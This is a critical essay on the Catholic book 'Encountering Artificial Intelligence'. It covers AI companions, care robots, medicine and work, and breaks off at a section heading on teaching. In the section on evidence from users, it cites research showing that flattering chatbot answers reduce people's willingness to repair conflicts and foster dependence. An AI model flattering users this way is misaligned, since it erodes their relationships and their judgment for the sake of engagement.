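# Work, relationships, warfare and society in "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" by Matthew J. Gaudet and co-authors

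## The book and the test it applies to AI

*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a work of Catholic theology and ethics about what AI is, how it affects relations between people, and how people and institutions should use it. Twenty North American theologians, philosophers and ethicists wrote it at the invitation of the Centre for Digital Culture, an office of the Vatican's Dicastery (department) for Culture and Education. Matthew J. Gaudet, Noreen Herzfeld, Paul Scherz and Jordan Wales were the lead authors and editors. The chapters are unsigned, but the footnotes show that the history of personhood in chapter 2 relies on Wales's earlier articles, and the account of encounter in chapter 4 on a book by Herzfeld.

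The group had planned to first meet in March 2020, but the pandemic moved its work online. Three working groups met monthly until September 2022, when the members gathered at Santa Clara University in California and decided to write a position paper. They more or less finished it in Rome in June 2023. It came out as a free download that December and in print the next year.

In the foreword, Paul Tighe, a senior official of the dicastery, likens the book to an *instrumentum laboris*, the working document that the Vatican gives a meeting of bishops for discussion. A Vatican office convened the authors and holds the copyright, but the book is the work of scholars and not official Church teaching. Tighe also announced a further gathering, with scholars from the rest of the world and from other disciplines, that would use the book as its starting point.

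Gaudet teaches ethics to engineers. He directs the ethics programs of Santa Clara's School of Engineering and chairs its general engineering department, according to Santa Clara University's profile, *Matthew Gaudet*. His publications date back to a 2011 article on just war and reconciliation and include journal issues on university ethics and on teachers without permanent posts. He has also written two papers on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person approving each attack. One paper has "culture of encounter" in its title and the other has "technocratic paradigm", the book's two most important phrases. In 2022 he and Brian Green, later a contributor to the book, edited a special issue of the *Journal of Moral Theology* on AI. He said in an interview for the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Gaudet and Green Co-Edit Special AI Issue* that part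 of his vocation was to make hard ethical discussions digestible for "the ethical layperson", someone without a doctorate in philosophy or theology.

### From the person to encounter

*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* begins with an account of what a person is, drawn from the doctrine of the Trinity, the Christian belief that the one God is three persons. In ancient Rome, *persona* meant an actor's mask, and then the public role that a citizen played for the city. Someone without a role hardly counted. When Tertullian used the word for the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit in the third century, he explicitly rejected the idea that they were three masks worn by one God. In the account that later prevailed, the three differ only in their relations to each other, with each giving or receiving the same divine life. Human beings, as images of this God, exist for relationships, though their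 existence does not depend on them as that of the divine persons does. Someone who refuses to give himself to anyone is still a person, but he lives less fully as one.

This raises a worry about people who cannot visibly give themselves, such as infants, some disabled people, or a patient in a vegetative state. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* replies that a being is a person if it belongs to a kind that ordinarily has these capacities, whether or not it can show them itself. By this rule the patient is a person, and a good performance alone is not enough to make a machine one.

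*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* argues that an AI would need consciousness to have a relationship, though consciousness alone would not be enough. The book takes its working definition of consciousness from the philosopher John Searle: the states of awareness that begin when someone wakes and last until sleep, each of them private and each with a feel to it. Of the opposing views, it takes the philosopher John Danaher's most seriously. In rough outline, he argues that people never observe a friend's goodwill directly but infer it from years of consistent conduct. If a robot's conduct were just as consistent, it would be arbitrary to refuse the same inference.

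"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" answers with the example of a planetarium. A visitor who did not know about the screen would have good grounds for believing that she was looking at the night sky, but she would be wrong. Good grounds for believing in a friendship likewise do not make it real. Inferring feelings from conduct also works between humans partly because they share a biology, which robots lack.

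This seems right, but it shows only that a machine's behavior could mislead us. Elsewhere in the same chapter, "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" accepts the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's view that neither behavior nor any current scientific measurement can settle whether a person-like robot is conscious. Yet the book states flatly that today's systems have no interior life. That may be true, but the planetarium argument does not establish it.

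Bernard Prusak, a philosopher, criticizes the same point in his review, *Vatican research group's book outlines AI's 'brave new world'* (2024). He thinks the book has the order backward and should start with a close description of friendship, which would show what AI cannot supply. Two people, he points out, are each aware of the other's awareness of their own awareness, and so on upward, whereas his dog reaches only the first level. He also objects to a passage allowing that God could make a machine conscious, because it treats consciousness as a thing that could be put into an object. His approach may not avoid the difficulty, though. Prusak himself says robots may one day behave indistinguishably from people, and a description of friendship that covers only what friends do would then fit the robots too.

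Full relationship also takes a body. Here the authors use four marks of genuine encounter from the Swiss Protestant theologian Karl Barth: two people look each other in the eye, speak and listen to each other, help each other, and do so gladly. They expect machines to imitate all four. But the program behind a robot's eyes may change with the next update, a user cannot know who else is listening, and help without freedom or feeling is not glad. Behind this lies a point about vulnerability. People age, fall ill and die, and they comfort one another as beings to whom the same things will happen. (A footnote makes room for relations with angels and with the dead.)

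Medieval writers distinguished *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the simple grasp of what a thing is, such as seeing an apple as an apple. Reasoning was meant to serve that grasp. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* traces how *intellectus* dropped out of the account of intelligence as Francis Bacon sought knowledge for practical relief, Descartes treated matter as mechanism, and Hobbes treated thought as calculation. In 1955 the computer scientist John McCarthy defined the problem of AI as making a machine behave in ways people would call intelligent in a human. The book challenges this view with John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who reads no Chinese gives good answers to Chinese messages by following a rule book, although neither he nor the room understands them.

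Progress in AI barely affects the book's position. "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" described the systems of 2023 as narrow, each built for a particular application, and that description soon became outdated. But little in the argument depends on it. The book accepts that machines could perform arbitrarily well but denies that performance is understanding. The drawback is that no performance, however good, could count as evidence against this position.

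The book's main test for any use of AI is encounter, which sums up these requirements. Encounter is a meeting in which persons are present to each other and share in each other's experience. The term comes from Pope Francis, who said that when faced with another's suffering, it is not enough to think "what a shame", and that one must draw near and touch. The threat to encounter is what Francis called the technocratic paradigm, the habit of treating people and nature as material to control and make efficient. "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" argues that this paradigm distorts our view of the human being, reduced to an operator who manipulates conditions, and of the world, including other people, reduced to raw material.

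"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" argues that no present AI can be a party to an encounter, although its title uses the word more loosely. The useful test is therefore how a system affects encounters among people, and between people and God. This test applies with much more force to an AI companion (a chatbot or robot sold as a friend, partner or source of comfort) than to a spam filter.

### Principles, spheres and the example of the family

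*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* draws on Catholic social teaching, the Church's body of teaching on social and economic life, usually dated from the 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum*. Its central idea is the common good, meaning the social conditions that let people flourish, both as groups and as individuals. Solidarity is a lasting commitment to the good of every person, especially the excluded. Subsidiarity means leaving each decision to the smallest group able to make it, with larger bodies helping where that group cannot cope. For example, a school's parents and teachers might choose its software, while a national law limits what the software may record about children.

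Applying a principle like this takes prudence, the practical judgment that fits a general rule to a particular case. Prudence grows with use, which is why the book is concerned about deskilling, the loss of a practical or moral skill because a machine now does the task. "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" takes the idea of moral deskilling from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who feared that people might lose some of their capacity for compassion if robots cared for others in their place.

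The first chapter of *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* reviews the many lists of AI principles that companies and governments have issued, and argues that they win agreement by staying vague. Everyone opposes bias, for example, but even statisticians dispute what counts as bias in a given case. In a footnote, the book argues that Catholic principles are more definite because they rest on a concrete picture of the human person. It also acknowledges there that these principles do not determine specific legislation either, so the advantage is one of degree, and it is largest for readers who already accept that picture.

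Chapter 6 adds three claims about technology in general. Technology is not neutral. It does not determine its own use, because people can turn a tool to ends far from the ones its makers had in mind. And it is always part of a social setting, so nobody can judge it in isolation. Together, the first two claims imply that users are not solely to blame for a technology's harms and that its effects are not inevitable. In an example from the first chapter, models for sorting job applications learned to favor men even after their builders had removed gender from the data, because other details in the applications revealed it. The preference was in the tool before any recruiter used it, but an employer could test for it, correct it or decline to use the ranking. How much harm it did would also depend on how many other employers relied on the same product.

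Gaudet and his co-authors apply all this in chapter 7, which is nearly five times as long as chapter 6. They do not think a general ethics of AI is enough, because AI in a hospital brings different risks from AI in an army, so they examine eight spheres: family, education, health care, law and politics, the military, work, culture and the natural world. For each, they set out an ideal of what the sphere is for and compare AI's effects with it. Their verdicts therefore depend mostly on the ideal. Two people who agree on every fact about a classroom chatbot may still reach opposite verdicts if they disagree about what a school is for.

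The family illustrates the test. Theologians call the family ordered to love, meaning that love is its purpose and the measure of everything else in it. It is also where people first learn responsibility for others. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* holds that AI can serve this purpose and can also obstruct it. The book lists real benefits, including help with organizing a household, daily chores, medical information and protection. Each of these is a gain in efficiency, and so is a machine that reads to the children at bedtime, but they differ when judged by the standard of love. A calendar assistant that frees an hour serves the family well if the parents spend that hour with their children. The reading machine saves the same hour by removing one of the occasions the family exists for. A tired parent may still use it now and then, and deciding how often takes prudence.

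### Reviews and later Vatican documents

Prusak judged the book a great success as a starting point for discussion. He found less to wonder at in the ethical half, but liked its persistent focus on who benefits from the race to adopt AI. Naoise Grenham, who advises the Catholic bishops of England and Wales on AI, was warmer in his review for the Centre for Enterprise, Markets and Ethics, *'Encountering Artificial Intelligence' edited by Gaudet et al*. He recommended the book as a textbook and named several subjects that need closer attention: AI deception and hallucination, the creative industries, and AI's effect on how people think and write.

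Jodi Hunt called the book indispensable for theologians and ministers in *Review of Encountering Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which appeared in the journal that co-publishes the series. More usefully, Hunt argued that the book covers many topics but in too little depth, that it would have gained from longer exchange with working computer scientists, and that some of its policy advice stays abstract where legislators or designers could have made it specific. The author list supports the point about computer scientists, since it includes philosophers and theologians but no AI developer.

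A harsher objection is that "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" uncritically accepts the industry's account of AI by treating it as one thing with great powers and asking only whether people use it well or badly. Parts of the book invite this objection. But the introduction departs from the industry's account by warning that words like "learning" mislead when people apply them to machines, and by counting tin miners in Indonesia and data workers in Kenya as part of what AI is.

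Two Vatican documents have since covered much of the same ground with more authority. In January 2025, the Vatican's doctrinal office and the Dicastery for Culture and Education jointly issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. Pope Francis approved it, so unlike the book it is official teaching. Grenham, in the CEME review, sees the book's clear influence on the note's form and content. This is his judgment as a reader, and the dicastery's part in both texts would explain some of the likeness.

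*Magnifica Humanitas*, from May 2026, ranks higher. It is an encyclical, a letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church, and Leo XIV devotes more than 42,000 words to protecting human dignity in the age of AI. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Are we Building Babel or Jerusalem?* reports that five Santa Clara scholars read the encyclical right away and held a public panel. Green took it to mean that technology should help people build a better future together, not replace them. Ann Skeet, who had joined some of the group's early discussions, welcomed it as an alternative to a business vision of AI that many people do not want.

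## AI companions, care robots and medicine

Gaudet and colleagues are much more critical of AI friends and lovers than of care robots and medical software. The difference comes from an argument about how a made-to-order companion affects the person who buys it. They oppose any use of AI or robots that completely replaces people in relationships. They also rule out marriage to a machine, because spouses promise to stay together in sickness and until death, and a machine doesn't get sick or die.

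### The case against an AI partner

The argument starts from Karl Barth's four marks of encounter (eye contact, speech, help and gladness), which the authors think a machine can only imitate. People who look each other in the eye cannot hide, and Barth contrasted this with faceless bureaucracy. A robot has eyes, but the company that runs it stays hidden. Speech matters because people reveal themselves through it, and a chatbot may have no stable self to reveal. Help must be mutual. Barth wrote that he needed other people's assistance as a fish needs water, so a companion that needs nothing cannot meet this standard, however useful it is.

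People respond to the imitation anyway. A child knows that she is making up her doll's feelings and can stop, but the robot ethicist Kate Darling argues that empathy for a sociable machine is less voluntary. In one experiment the book cites in support, people who watched videos of violence against a dinosaur robot reacted as if they were watching torture. In another, more empathetic people hesitated longer before striking a robot, especially if they had heard a story about its life.

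An AI companion sells because it seems like a person, but its maker shapes it to the buyer's wishes, so she gets what no friend could give her, an apparent person entirely at her disposal. The authors remark that nobody would buy an app that turned a household companion into a bedridden invalid. Treating a real person as entirely at one's disposal would wrong that person. The authors don't think it wrongs a machine, which they believe has no inner life, but they think it trains the owner. They compare her to the slaveholder in Frederick Douglass's autobiography who at first treated him as one human being should treat another, but whose tender heart "became stone" under slavery's influence.

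Gaudet and his co-authors fear that people who own AI companions will come to value everyone by performance, and will see a difficult or dull friend as a faulty product. This would revive the ancient Roman idea of personhood as a mask, with each user deciding who counts as a person.

But some users may not know that an online friend is a machine, so they can hardly get used to owning it. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* argues that the harm to them comes from how little the friend asks. Because the companion is a product that has to sell, it will never annoy its users or make them rethink who they are, and love will come to mean having their wishes met. I find this more convincing than the comparison with slavery, since it doesn't depend on whether users believe the friend is a machine.

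This argument depends on companies continuing to make undemanding companions. A firm could sell one that argues and asks for favors. The authors reply that users would have picked such challenges from a list of options, but this applies only to users who know what they have bought.

The claim that AI is not conscious supports the point about mutuality. If AI turned out to be conscious, a person and an AI might share experience, though still not a life of aging and illness. The objection to ownership would also be much stronger, because the buyer would own someone.

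The claim about habit is empirical, but the robot experiments do not test it. They measured how people reacted to a robot at the time, not how they treated other people later. If anything, reluctance to hit a robot suggests that empathy is intact. Douglass's owner also had power over a real person, backed by law and custom, so her situation was very different from that of someone using a subscription app.

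### Evidence from users

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment by Kim and McGill that comes closest to testing the habit claim. People who had watched a robot dance were more willing to condone inhumane treatment of service workers than people who had watched a robot move objects. This links humanlike machines to a harsher view of people, but the experiment used a video and measured stated attitudes, and none of the participants owned a robot.

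The worry about undemanding friends has better support. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people considered a conflict with someone else after reading or receiving a chatbot's answers. Flattering answers made them less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% in a hypothetical chat and 10% in a live one. Those answers also mentioned the other person less often. Yet participants trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again, which gives companies a commercial reason to make chatbots flatter people. The experiments measured intentions, not later behavior.

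Trials on loneliness are less alarming. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished the 21 days, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that four weeks later the word games had been more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, the participants had not sought out a companion, and three weeks is a short time for a person's character to change.

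*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Average loneliness and socializing both fell slightly, but every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who talked to it longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, but they chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led them to talk more. People randomly assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those assigned to open-ended ones.

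In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 people who had chosen for themselves to use Character.AI, a companion app where people talk to invented characters. They reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier social use at that point was associated with lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with people in person. The effects were small. The analysis accounted for how users felt at the start, but it cannot show that the app caused the decline because users were not randomly assigned.

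The most useful result for the encounter test comes from *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84% had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not company. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment, although their general well-being had not measurably changed. Some of them had asked friends, relatives or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. The book's strongest warnings are about simulated lovers, but ordinary requests for help are also encounters, and a good assistant makes many of them unnecessary.

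Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It faced state investigations and lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children to suicide and self-harm, as The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026). In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company put the winning bid in its bankruptcy auction at over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The sale covers the platform, its AI models and 21 million user accounts. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reported that the standard sale contract left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia.

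The sale complicates the argument about ownership, because the company behind a companion app owns the companion and can sell it together with users' accounts. The book guesses in a footnote that firms will lease household androids by subscription, but its main argument still treats the user as the master. This case better fits the book's simpler warning that someone talking to a computer cannot know who is listening or storing the words.

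### Care robots

Gaudet and colleagues think care robots can be worth using even if they are imperfect. A robot may be available when no person is, and it can give an elderly or disabled person more independence while lightening a caregiver's work. They give Paro, a robot seal with large eyes, as a favorable example. Selma Šabanović and Wan-Ling Chang found that it calmed elderly people and helped them process their emotions, much as a therapy dog does. Sherry Turkle, who studies people's attachments to machines, saw nursing home residents tell Paro their secrets. She was more worried when nursing homes tried My Real Baby, a lifelike robot infant, because residents might begin to replace people with robots, not just pets.

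*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* accepts machines that supplement human care but not those that replace it. The same robot can do either. Paro supplements care if a daughter still visits her mother on Sundays, but replaces it if she stops coming because her mother seems content. The book therefore recommends that care robots never replace expert professional care or relieve families and society of their duty to accompany the old.

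The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow reject the distinction. They argue that a robot's apparent affection makes people happier only by deceiving them about what the robot is, and that this harms them even if they enjoy it. *Encountering Artificial Intelligence* presents this objection without answering it, but the book's evidence suggests a partial answer. If people feel for a robot even when they know how it works, then comfort does not require a false belief, and a resident can enjoy stroking Paro as she might enjoy a film. The objection still applies to someone with dementia who believes that the seal is alive.

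Another worry comes from the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who compares imitation feeling to counterfeit money, which lowers the value of real currency once enough of it circulates. Shannon Vallor fears moral deskilling among caregivers, who also learn from looking after others to trust that someone will one day look after them. A robot brought in to prevent burnout could take over the work and leave them with "liberation from care rather than liberation to care". That is a good reason to keep families involved, but a weaker reason to ask an exhausted, badly paid aide to go without help.

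People also come to care about the machines. They name their robot vacuum cleaners and feel bad when one falls down the stairs. Some writers argue that robot rights would dangerously distract from justice for people. Darling would protect robots from abuse because cruelty to them may spread to people. The philosopher David Gunkel thinks their protection should not depend only on human welfare.

*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* bases its own view of how to treat machines on the sixth-century Rule of Saint Benedict, under which the monk in charge of a monastery's supplies must treat its tools like the sacred vessels of the altar. This instruction comes just after one to care for the sick, children, guests and the poor. On this view, a machine deserves careful handling, but never at a person's expense or as a person's equal. Darling's argument, like the case against AI partners, assumes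 that how people treat machines affects how they treat each other. The evidence needed to support that assumption is missing in both cases.

### Medicine

The book describes medicine as the public form of the bodily care that families give. It lists many ways AI could help. Chatbots could sort patients by urgency, insulin pumps could adjust to each patient, and remote care could spare people in rural Africa or the rural United States a long journey. Software could also read scans, suggest treatments and track epidemics.

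The authors described the diagnostic programs of 2023 as still in testing. The MASAI trial in Sweden has since produced strong results for one use, reading mammograms. It randomly assigned women in the public screening program to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, AI-supported reading detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 and standard reading detected 5.1, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, with 44% less reading work for radiologists. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference was not significant.

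AI for reading mammograms should pass the encounter test. Radiologists usually read these scans away from the patient, so the software displaces little human contact. But it matters how hospitals use the time saved. The authors fear that hospitals will use efficient scheduling to see more patients and give each one less of the doctor's attention.

Gaudet and his co-authors see a threat to three goods of medicine: the physician's presence, the patient's trust and the patient's own story. A physician is supposed to stay with a suffering person as well as find the right treatment, and remote or automated care makes it easier to fail at both. Patients may feel deceived if they learn that a kind message came from a machine, or may hold back if they don't know who will analyze what they say, though the co-authors concede that some would rather describe their symptoms to a robot. A system that works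 from measurable symptoms can also crowd out the patient's account of what an illness means in her life. A pianist, for example, may care more about a slight tremor than about a far more dangerous blood pressure reading.

Relying on AI could also erode doctors' skills. On this point, the book claims only that alerts from decision-support software interrupt visits and weaken doctors' other ways of running them. The MASAI figures cover radiologists reading scans with the software, so they don't show how well those radiologists would read if it failed after years of use.

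The book's clearest case of harm is an American algorithm that Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined in *Science* in 2019. Health systems used it to find high-risk patients who needed extra care, but it defined risk by expected cost. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one received $9,000 of treatment last year and the other received $5,000 because she had less access to doctors. A program that ranks patients by cost will put the first one ahead. Black patients had historically received less care, so the algorithm directed more help to white patients with similar needs. Better cost predictions would not have fixed this, since the program could forecast every bill correctly and still miss the sickest people. The remedy is to predict illness instead. The case also illustrates what the authors mean by the technocratic paradigm, because someone substituted an easily measured number for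 the good that medicine is for.

The authors also worry about how people will use predictions. One company offers genetic risk scores for embryos so that parents can implant the ones likely to be healthiest, and insurers could use similar forecasts to refuse coverage. A more accurate program would make this problem worse, because the authors object to accepting or rejecting a life on the basis of a forecast.

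### Advice to users and families

Gaudet and colleagues admit that few people can opt out of a hospital or workplace that uses AI. They ask individuals to learn what a system does and where it is dangerous, much as drivers learn about icy roads without studying engines. Because algorithms reinforce whatever users bring to them, whether anger, lust or a desire for prayer, they think the most important part of using AI well happens offline. They recommend silence and prayer, a creative activity such as gardening or singing in a choir, and friendships with people nearby. Neighbors and fellow parishioners are valuable partly because no algorithm selected them. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives this advice some support, since people who gave up AI assistants saw more of other people.

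"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" also advises families to keep some menial care for themselves. The authors think that giving a machine the washing and feeding to save human time for conversation misunderstands charity, which people can express through the smallest acts. A son who cuts up his father's dinner is also keeping him company. This advice is harder to follow for people who do such work alone every day, and the book's approval of machines that support caregivers matters most for them.

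The book ends with seven questions for self-examination, such as whether readers feel energized or depleted after using social media and other apps, whether they use their phones more than they would like, and whether technology has helped their prayer or distracted them from it. None mentions treating a chatbot as a friend. The closest is whether readers turn to technology in social situations instead of to the people around them. That question is little help to someone who talks to a chatbot because nobody else is there.

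## Work and education

Many people meet others outside their family mainly through work and school. Gaudet and colleagues therefore judge AI in both places by its effect on relationships as well as on results. An office can produce more, and a class can score higher, while the people in them interact less.

### Why a job is more than income

*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* takes its view of work mainly from John Paul II. In his 1981 encyclical *Laborem Exercens*, he called work a fundamental part of human life on earth and wrote that people who work reflect the action of the Creator. A carpenter who makes a table earns money, but she also exercises judgment and leaves something of herself in the result. If a firm replaced her with a machine and kept paying her to stay at home, she would still lose the chance to use her judgment and put something of herself into what she makes.

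The workplace is also a place of encounter. The Second Vatican Council, a meeting of the world's bishops in the 1960s, held that workers should help decide their own conditions and that forming unions is a basic human right. "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" calls for unions to be communities that teach and support their members as well as bargain for them. It also finds encounter in contracts. Benedict XVI argued that markets depend on trust, and that friendship and solidarity can exist within business dealings as well as outside them.

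Many jobs, however, express very little of the person who does them. The authors answer with a study of hospital cleaners who took pride in their work because they saw it as part of caring for patients, and they conclude that any job can have this kind of meaning for someone. But they also see that an employer could exploit this, because people who believe their dignity comes from their work may accept long hours and low pay to keep it. The authors think that workers instead give dignity to their tasks by pursuing something good through them, so someone without a job keeps her full dignity, though she has lost one way of expressing it.

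### The harms to workers

*Encountering Artificial Intelligence* says that AI can remove drudgery, get the same work done in fewer hours, and help people who speak different languages work together. The first danger is replacement, which used to threaten mostly industrial workers and now threatens artists, musicians and writers. The authors say that machines can never truly replace these professions, because their work expresses human nature. This claim is about what art is, and it will not stop publishers from buying cheaper illustrations. The authors admit that machines are already replacing many crafts.

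Jobs that survive can get worse. The authors fear that a worker will become "merely the hands of an algorithm", with no judgment left to exercise. For example, a warehouse worker's headset might tell her which shelf to go to, what to pick up and how many seconds she has. Her wage may be the same as before, so the harm would not appear in income statistics.

Digital work leaves records that let employers track when people start and stop, where they are, what they write to colleagues and whether they are typing. Gaudet and his co-authors expect that managers who can see every step of the work will be tempted to dictate it, and that workers who feel distrusted will trust their employer less.

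Unions could resist all this, but technology companies have often fought them. Organizing is also harder when online workers may never meet and scheduling software can put colleagues on different shifts, although the authors add that social media can make it easier. They also worry about concentrated wealth, because only a few large corporations have the computing power, energy and data to develop AI. They compare this with Pope Pius XI's complaint in 1931 that a few people were very rich while countless others had no property, and like him they call for regulation. AI also harms workers outside offices, including miners of rare earth minerals, transport workers on unfair wages, and people who clean up language models in poor conditions, all of whom would need protection whether or not AI eliminates office jobs.

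*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's 2025 note on AI, repeats several of these warnings. It says AI can deskill workers, subject them to automated surveillance and confine them to rigid, repetitive tasks.

### Advice to employers

The authors think managers may reasonably want to know whether employees are doing their work. They ask managers to find ways other than AI surveillance to hold people accountable, but do not describe any. Accountability without surveillance is easy for a programmer, since her manager can agree with her on what she will finish by Friday and look at it then. It is harder for a night guard, whose good work leaves nothing to inspect. The authors do not call for a ban on monitoring, and they accept that cautious monitoring might lead to some sensible policies.

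Gaudet and his co-authors also want employers to protect life outside work. Email arrives at all hours, video meetings interrupt family vacations, and scheduling software can fill every shift efficiently while leaving people unable to plan their week. The same tools can give workers more freedom, depending on who controls them. A nurse can use an app to pick her own shifts, but an employer can also use one to schedule a shop assistant with only a night's notice.

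Third, they ask employers to use AI to increase inner motivation, which they divide into mastery (getting better at something), autonomy (doing it one's own way) and purpose (improving the world). They argue that these motives are more powerful than pay or the fear of dismissal and make people work harder and with greater joy. They cite as evidence a review by Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, which combined results for more than 212,000 people in schools, workplaces and physical activities.

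The review supports only part of this claim. Inner motivation predicted performance, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. But Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford found that inner motivation better predicted how well people did something, while incentives better predicted how much they did. A call center that wants more calls per hour may well get them by paying bonuses, while a hospital that wants careful diagnoses has more reason to rely on its doctors' interest in the work. The review also does not establish the point about joy, because it covered performance and left well-being and job satisfaction to future research.

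It also found that inner motivation mattered less to performance when incentives depended directly on performance, which would have helped the authors' argument more. Software that measures everything a worker does makes it easy to tie her pay to performance, and this may leave less room for the motives the authors want to encourage.

Some evidence also supports the specific advice. *Performance, incentives, and needs for autonomy, competence, and relatedness* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Nassrelgrgawi, 2016) combined results for 30,648 people and found that performance correlated with a sense of competence (0.37), autonomy (0.28) and connection to others (0.25). Competence is close to what Gaudet and his co-authors call mastery, and connection is close to what they call encounter. The correlations are modest, and causation may partly run the other way, since employers tend to give good workers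 more freedom.

### The spreadsheet and the entry-level job

"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" uses the spreadsheet as an example of technology improving a job. When Microsoft introduced Excel, some accountants feared for their jobs, because many of them spent their days erasing and recalculating figures. Once software did that, they could move on to more interesting work, such as evaluating risk. The authors say there is no guarantee that AI will have the same effect.

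Payroll records suggest that AI's effect on employment depends on a worker's age. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) tracked 3.5 to 5 million U.S. employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. They found no sign of widespread job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

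Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Relative to where each group started, employment in the first ended about 19% below the second. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than laying more of them off. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI mainly to do a task for them. Where people use it mainly to help them do the task, employment held steady or rose, especially for experienced workers.

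AI may not have caused all of this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes borrowing costs a less likely explanation. Growth in exposed jobs has also stalled. Nela Richardson of ADP's research arm reported that employment in June 2026 was 0.2% lower than a year before in highly exposed occupations and 0.6% higher in the least exposed ones.

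The spreadsheet story may still hold for an accountant who already has a job. But beginners also learned what the figures meant by doing the dull calculations. "Encountering Artificial Intelligence" advises people to learn every step of a process before they automate it, so that they know what they are handing over and where the AI could go wrong. This is good advice, but it assumes that somebody will hire them to learn. If firms stop hiring beginners because software does their work, people will have nowhere to get the training they need to become the experienced staff of 2040.

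"Encountering Artificial Intelligence" repeats Pope Francis's call to keep steady employment for everyone as a goal, but it says little about what to do if jobs become much scarcer and proposes no specific income policy. The authors' principles could support one, since they quote the Council's teaching that everyone has a right to enough of the earth's goods for themselves and their family, whether or not they have a job. Francis wrote in 2020 that it might be time to consider a universal basic wage. An income would not replace what the authors value most in work, though, so they would also have to say where people without jobs could find purpose and company.

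### Can AI create anything new?

Gaudet and colleagues argue that generative AI is not truly creative. They write that it predicts the most likely response to a prompt and, like all AI, only remixes past data, so it cannot offer an original insight into reality. They fear that culture will stagnate if people rely on it.

Results from 2026 count strongly against the claim about remixing. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) described 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on a single day in October. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on a standard approximation is intractably hard. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked toward a proof for years, said the proof introduces a completely new code (a way of representing information with built-in redundancy). Another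 result was a faster way to multiply matrices, using a completely different approach from earlier methods. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models in November to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends a conjecture from 1859.

Most human proofs also rearrange existing mathematics, so calling a machine's new proof a "remix" in that sense does not distinguish the machine from a mathematician.

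Art may differ from mathematics because part of what people value in a poem about grief is that somebody grieved, whereas a proof is equally valid whoever finds it. This defense of human art relies on the authors' view that AI has no inner life, not on how AI produces text. It also concerns what a work means to people, so it gives no reason to expect that AI will run out of new ideas.

Gaudet and his co-authors worry about AI's effect on human skill, whether or not AI is creative. They think the outline is often the most important part of writing, so someone who only edits a machine's draft has already let the machine direct her thinking. They compare this with recorded music, which let people listen without learning an instrument or knowing anyone who played one. Better AI makes the problem worse because it gives people more reason to start from its draft.

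Moshkovitz's experience fits the authors' theology of work better than their account of creativity. No one had taken her job or her salary, but her husband, Aaronson, wrote that a robot had achieved a central aspiration of her career. She found the proof too badly written for anyone to read without AI help. But she could also imagine a wonderful future for mathematicians with creative ideas that AI could check and carry out, which is much like what the spreadsheet did for accountants.

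### What a teacher is for

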